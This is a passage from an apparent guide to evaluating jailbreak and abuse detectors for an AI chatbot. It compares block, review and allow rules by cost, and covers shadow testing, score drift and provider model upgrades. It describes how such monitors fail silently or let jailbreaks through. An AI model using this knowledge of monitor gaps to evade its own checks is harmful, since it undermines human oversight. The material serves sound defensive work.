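| Rule | Jailbreaks missed | Harmless messages refused | Messages reviewed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Review everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
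| Block everything | 0 | 999,000 | 0 | 999,000 |
| Block if A fires | 200 | 9,990 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Block if A or B fires | 152 | 14,900 | 0 | 22,500 |
| Review if A fires | 200 | 0 | 10,790 | 12,200 |
| Review if A or B fires | 152 | 0 | 15,800 | 10,800 |

Detector B makes the combined rule's results worse when its alarm leads to a block and better when it leads to a review. A removal test therefore measures a detector's value only within the rule being tested, and the company should repeat the test after changing what the alarms lead to.

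An average over several test sets can hide the effect of one part of the rule. Zaratiana and colleagues tested their guard model on chatbot replies with and without an override based on its harm categories. The average F1 was 82.7 in both cases, but the override raised the score by 2.1 points on HarmBench and lowered it by 0.4 to 0.9 points on the other three sets, including one built to catch needless refusals. Whether to keep the override depends on which set is most like the company's traffic. The researchers also read a sample of the errors and found that some of the "false alarms" were prompts that a reasonable person would flag, so the company should read some of the cases where its rule and the labels disagree before trusting the error counts.

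The fitted weights of a merged score can show that most of the detectors contribute little or nothing. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes a weighted sum of three signals of risk in a conversation, each scaled from 0 to 1. With the default weights, the sum's AUROC on a test with five kinds of attack was 0.523, close to guessing. A search for better weights raised it to 0.784, but the weights were 0, 0.05 and 0.95, so the best merged score depended almost entirely on one signal.

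### Beating a rule that does no work

The first three rows of that table need no detectors, and any rule that uses detectors should beat the one with the lowest loss. For the company, that is allowing everything, with a loss of 50,000 a day. The original any-alarm rule with all five detectors does worse. If the false alarms of C, D and E are independent of the others, it refuses about 44,200 harmless messages a day, and its loss is about 51,800. The calculation leaves out the abuse and leaked keys that C, D and E stop, but those benefits have to justify about 29,300 extra refusals a day.

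When the target event is common, flagging everything can be a strong baseline. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested scanners that read an AI agent's configuration before it runs and flag capabilities its task doesn't need. About 43% of the capabilities were unnecessary, so a scanner that flagged all of them had an F1 of 0.601. Only one of seven rule-based scanners clearly did better. It flagged a capability if any of its five rules did, and had an F1 of 0.654 (the 95% interval for its lead was 0.030 to 0.077). It found 91% of the unnecessary capabilities, and about half of its flags were right.

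Even that lead didn't hold across all six sources of the configurations. On two of them, the combination scored below flagging everything, by 0.010 and 0.004. On the configurations that both judged, a language model that played no part in the labelling scored 0.695, compared with 0.648 for the combination.

A rule with a low F1 score can still be useful in combination. One rule, which looked for privilege escalation, had an F1 of only 0.020 because it rarely fired, but 81% of its flags were right. Adding a detector like that to an any-alarm rule can catch more cases with almost no extra false alarms.

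Trivial rules can also expose a flawed test. In one of the six sources, the capability the task needed always came first in the list. A rule that kept the first entry and flagged the rest, without reading any of them, scored a perfect 1.000. Zhao and colleagues concluded that scores on that source measure how the data was built. The company should check its own test set for similar shortcuts, such as jailbreaks that are all longer than the harmless messages.

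### Running the rule in shadow

Before switching to the new rule, the company can test it on live traffic while still acting on the old rule's results. Several products support this. DataRobot has a "report" action that records a detector's score and lets the content through, Moderation API calls the same idea "shadow flagging", and API7 has a monitor mode.

The checkpoint should log every score, not just the messages that the new rule would have stopped. API7 points out that a threshold set just above the scores in real traffic produces no hits, which looks the same as a detector that never ran. Logging every score makes it possible to tell the two apart.

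The most useful messages to read are those on which the old and new rules disagree. At this company, these would include messages like the pirate's, which the old rule blocks and the new one sends to review, and pairs of near misses, which the old rule allows. But shadow running can't show how people will react. A user whose message goes to review instead of being refused may wait, rephrase it or leave, and an attacker will learn from whatever the new rule lets through.

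After launch, moderators' decisions on the review queue provide labels. Moderation API has a tool that suggests new thresholds from resolved items, and recommends waiting until there are a few hundred. But the queue contains only messages that the rule sent there, so it can't reveal the jailbreaks that the rule allows. Random sampling would find few of them, because only 152 of the 984,000 allowed messages are jailbreaks and reviewers would have to read about 6,500 messages, on average, to find one. The company should sample most heavily just below the 0.4% cut-off and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

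Moderation API also advises changing one setting at a time, because otherwise nobody can tell which change affected the queue. If the company logs raw scores, it can replay each change separately and still launch them together.

### When the traffic changes, and when the model does

A fires on about 10,790 messages a day. A rise to 14,000 would be too large to be chance, but the cause could be a wave of attacks, a new group of harmless users or a change in A. To check whether A has changed, the company can run the same stored test messages through it every day. If their scores have moved, the detector has changed. Otherwise the change is in the traffic, and reviewers should read a sample of the new alarms.

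A fall to zero deserves the same attention. Before version 1.0.0 of API7's gateway, a detector with an empty value in certain settings screened no traffic, even though the dashboard showed it as active. The upgrade fixes some of these settings, so a detector that had screened nothing for months can suddenly start refusing requests. Sending a known jailbreak through the live checkpoint every hour would reveal both problems quickly.

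Providers don't promise that scores will stay the same between versions. Mistral warns, as OpenAI does, that policies built on its scores may need recalibration. Two past upgrades show what can change:

- The meaning of a score. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* announced that the new model's scores were calibrated to reflect how likely the content was to match a category. A threshold chosen for the previous model's scores could therefore give a different false-alarm rate with the new ones.
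- The target event. Mistral replaced the category "Dangerous and Criminal Content" with two separate categories and added one for jailbreaking. No rescaling can carry a threshold from the old combined category over to the new ones, because they measure different things.

Operators can sometimes choose when to upgrade. OpenAI's *Moderations* lists a dated model name, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, and another, omni-moderation-latest, that can point to newer models. The sample response in OpenAI's guide has the latter in its model field. A log that copied this field wouldn't show when the underlying model had changed, so the company should request the dated version and still run its daily test messages. Dated versions may eventually be withdrawn. Mistral, for example, has deprecated its model with the old categories and tells users to migrate.

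Suppose A's provider releases a version that scores the pirate message 0.55 instead of 0.80. With the old formula, the estimated chance of a jailbreak would fall from 10% to 3.3%, although the message hasn't changed. The company should run both versions on its stored test messages before switching. If both rank the messages in the same order, converting the new scores to the old scale is enough. If the order differs, the company has to set A's threshold again and refit the formula for A and B together, because the new version may overlap with B on different messages. It should then repeat the checks, run the new version in shadow, and record the date of the switch beside the new thresholds.
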